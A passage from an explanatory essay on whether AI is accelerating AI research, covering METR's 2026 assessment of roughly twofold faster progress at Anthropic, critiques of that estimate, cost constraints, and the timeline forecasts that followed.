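In the first case, efficiency would become infinite after 29 months. That is impossible, so the formula must fail at some point, but it doesn't show when. In the last case, progress slows but never reaches a ceiling, and if developers kept adding chips at a steady rate, progress would settle into ordinary exponential growth. Weak feedback therefore doesn't support the view that AI is late on the S-curve.

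Forethought judges that the true figure is probably above one. For language models, one analysis found that the compute needed to train a model to a given level halves about every eight months, with an estimated range of five to 14 months. By an informal estimate, the cost of running a model halves every 3.6 months, though that includes the effects of cheaper chips and lower profit margins. Forethought settles on a halving time of six months for both training and running models.

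Epoch AI reports that staff is growing threefold a year at Anthropic and 1.7-fold at OpenAI. Anthropic's staff doubles about every 7.6 months, so a six-month halving time implies about 1.3 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of effort, as measured by staff. With OpenAI's growth, the figure is 2.6. If the halving time is eight months, the figures fall to 0.95 and 2.0.

Staff numbers are a crude measure of effort, and this calculation also attributes to researchers gains that came from rapidly growing compute for experiments. If half the gains came from compute, Anthropic's figure of 1.3 falls to about 0.6. But efficiency measures miss most of the new abilities that better software has given the models, and Forethought thinks these may matter more. The true figure could therefore be above or below the threshold, and a field that is above it may not stay there. Forethought notes that in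 a survey of algorithms of all kinds, close to half the families showed essentially no gain in efficiency over several decades.

Forethought considers two obstacles: the fixed supply of compute for experiments and the months it takes to train each new model. In the fastest case above, the tenth doubling takes about three weeks, much less than today's largest training runs take. Better algorithms can shorten both experiments and training runs, and Forethought thinks this might be enough to keep progress accelerating. But a developer who shortens a run to save time gives up some of the gain from a longer one.

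Two METR researchers (2026), who wrote a paper on the economics of this feedback with seven economists, list more ways an acceleration could fade. Data or compute could run short, or AI could get better at skills specific to research. They did not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They think the least certain part of the feedback is how much a more capable model speeds up the search for better algorithms. Four months later, METR published the first outside attempt to measure the result inside a company.

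### What METR found at Anthropic

METR released its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Lorica adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that they did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

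Their main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reproduces METR's chart, in which scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards.

| Estimate | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from AECI | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other methods of analysis | 1.1× to 2.9× |
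| With models from all developers | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement of Anthropic | About 2× (1.3× or 3× would not be surprising) |

The main estimate implies that Anthropic made nearly two years' worth of progress, at the earlier pace, in one year. The 95% interval is well above zero acceleration, but it covers only the statistical uncertainty of one method. Some other reasonable choices, such as a different way of estimating the tests' difficulty, reduce the estimated acceleration to almost nothing.

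METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 with all developers included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Anthropic may also have sped up more than other companies, as we would expect if it had used AI more in its research.

METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and called this judgement substantially uncertain. It thought other causes had probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. This matters because an acceleration driven by a burst of spending on compute could end as soon as the spending slowed.

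AI was not yet making highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers saw signs that it might soon. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR found no strong diminishing returns and no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

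Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers move faster. Outsiders therefore have to decide how far to trust METR without seeing its estimates of algorithmic progress, its reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up, or the data that led it to rule out compute.

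There are good reasons to trust METR. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free use of their models. METR also published the uncomfortable facts that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between safety and capabilities, and that one member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic during or before the work and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's contribution. But METR needs the companies' permission to do such studies, and it acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions.

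Anthropic also said publicly in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

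### A steeper slope or a single jump?

The pattern could also come from one unusually good model. Suppose progress continued at 15 points a year and a single large model added another 14 points at once. That year's gain would be 29 points, as on METR's chart, but the next year's would be 15 again.

In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew the chart to test this idea. A jump at Claude Mythos Preview, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also matched the scores quite well. The multiple was 1.69 if the faster growth began ten weeks after an early version of Mythos became available, to give researchers time to use it. dprkay accepts that METR's evidence counts against a jump with no change in growth rate. Mowshowitz agrees, explaining that the public models alone could support a single jump, but the unreleased models on METR's chart do not.

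dprkay also suggests that the whole pattern might be noise, given the wide error bars, and that hiring may have contributed. Two of the eleven researchers whom METR quotes mentioned hiring, one of them as the biggest factor. On balance dprkay thinks that METR is right about the current pace, but that the acceleration was nearer 1.5-fold for much of 2026.

Public measurements give only weak support for a recent doubling of the pace. If 5 points on Anthropic's index correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, as they did on Epoch AI's index at its launch, going from 15 to 29 points a year would have cut the doubling time from four months to about two. But the longest published horizons still doubled only about every four months in the year to November 2026, so they don't show the acceleration that METR describes. The two findings don't contradict each other, because METR's estimate includes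 unreleased models, the two indices are different, and measurements of long horizons are very imprecise.

The feedback may also be expensive to maintain. dprkay reads an OpenAI chart as showing that AI use by a researcher at the 90th percentile of spending doubled between 10 July and 15 August, to $7,500 a day. Even if the real cost to OpenAI is a tenth of that, a few more doublings would make it hard to afford. Falling prices will help, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of a given benchmark score fell only five- to tenfold a year. Spending that doubled every five weeks would rise about a thousandfold in a year.

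### Why a doubling takes so much help

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much AI must be helping researchers if METR is right. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the redacted material.

Overall progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year, for a total of two. If the total rises to four and compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, which means they are improving three times as fast. But finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If these two matter equally and only labour has increased, tripling the rate of improvement takes nine times as much labour (three squared). Cotra gives a range of four- to ninefold for the start of the acceleration.

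AI's help then has to keep growing, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Human staff numbers are growing at about the old rate, so AI has to supply the extra labour. Cotra estimates that AI now makes researchers about ten times as productive, allowing for several months of accelerated work. Her estimate would be lower if AI also helped researchers waste less compute on bad experiments. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12, but people often misjudge their own productivity.

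By the same reasoning, an AI-driven acceleration could end without any shortage. If AI made researchers ten times as productive and then stopped improving as a research assistant, progress would be faster for a while, but ideas would get harder to find until growth fell back towards its old rate. Sustained acceleration requires AI to keep getting better at research. Cotra thinks this continued improvement is the reasonable default, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year.

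### The forecasts that followed

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, made its largest recent revision five days after METR's report. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They define this roughly as AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

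They inferred from METR's report that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, close to the figure we get by crediting AI with 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November. The estimate also put AI's contribution five months ahead of their original scenario.

They then tried several methods of extrapolation. Extending the recent pace without further acceleration gave a date between July and the end of 2027. Extending the productivity gains that staff report gave mid-2028. The runs of their full model that matched the new 1.7 figure had a median date of February 2027, but that date moved later when they also required the runs to show a smaller effect of 1.2 in May.

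Most of these methods rely on the same year of data from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The authors say that METR's report was their most important source and that they published quickly and may have made errors. Their forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress in 2025 had been slower than in their scenario, but three months after the August update they thought they had been too cautious. These are serious forecasts of what happens if the feedback continues, but they add no evidence that it will continue.

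They also leave out a deliberate slowdown. Chan and Huamani report that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry in September to improve its models more slowly. The airspeed record stopped rising partly because people chose not to pursue it, and AI progress could slow for a similar reason long before it reaches a technical limit.

### What acceleration implies about the ceiling

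Percentage growth on a logistic curve, r(1 - h/K), can rise only if r increases enough to outweigh the slowdown as h approaches the ceiling K. To see how large that increase must be for different ceilings, suppose that percentage growth in the time horizon doubled while the horizon rose from 5 hours to 40.

| Ceiling (hours) | Share of the ceiling reached at 40 hours | Increase in r needed |
|---|---|---|
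| 50 | 80% | 9.0× |
| 80 | 50% (the inflection point) | 3.8× |
| 1,000 | 4% | 2.07× |
| 1,000,000 | 0.004% | 2.00× |

If AI had passed its inflection point, r would have had to rise almost fourfold or more within a year. That is possible but much harder to explain than a twofold rise, so a real acceleration is good evidence against the late reading. It barely helps distinguish the early reading from the absent one, because the figures for ceilings of 1,000 and 1,000,000 hours differ by less than 4%, and METR's interval for the acceleration is far wider, from 1.5 to 2.8.

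A new method makes the ceiling, K, even harder to locate because it can raise K as well as the growth rate, r. Base models may have passed their own inflection point in late 2024, as Ge and colleagues' fit implies, at about the time reasoning models began a new climb. The fast growth that followed suggested that the new curve was still in its steep part, but didn't show how high it would go.

If the ceiling stays the same, faster research means progress approaches it sooner. With a ceiling of 1,000 hours and a doubling time of four months, the horizon would reach its inflection point in about a year and a half. With a doubling time of two months, that would take about nine months, and growth could look faster than ever until shortly before then.
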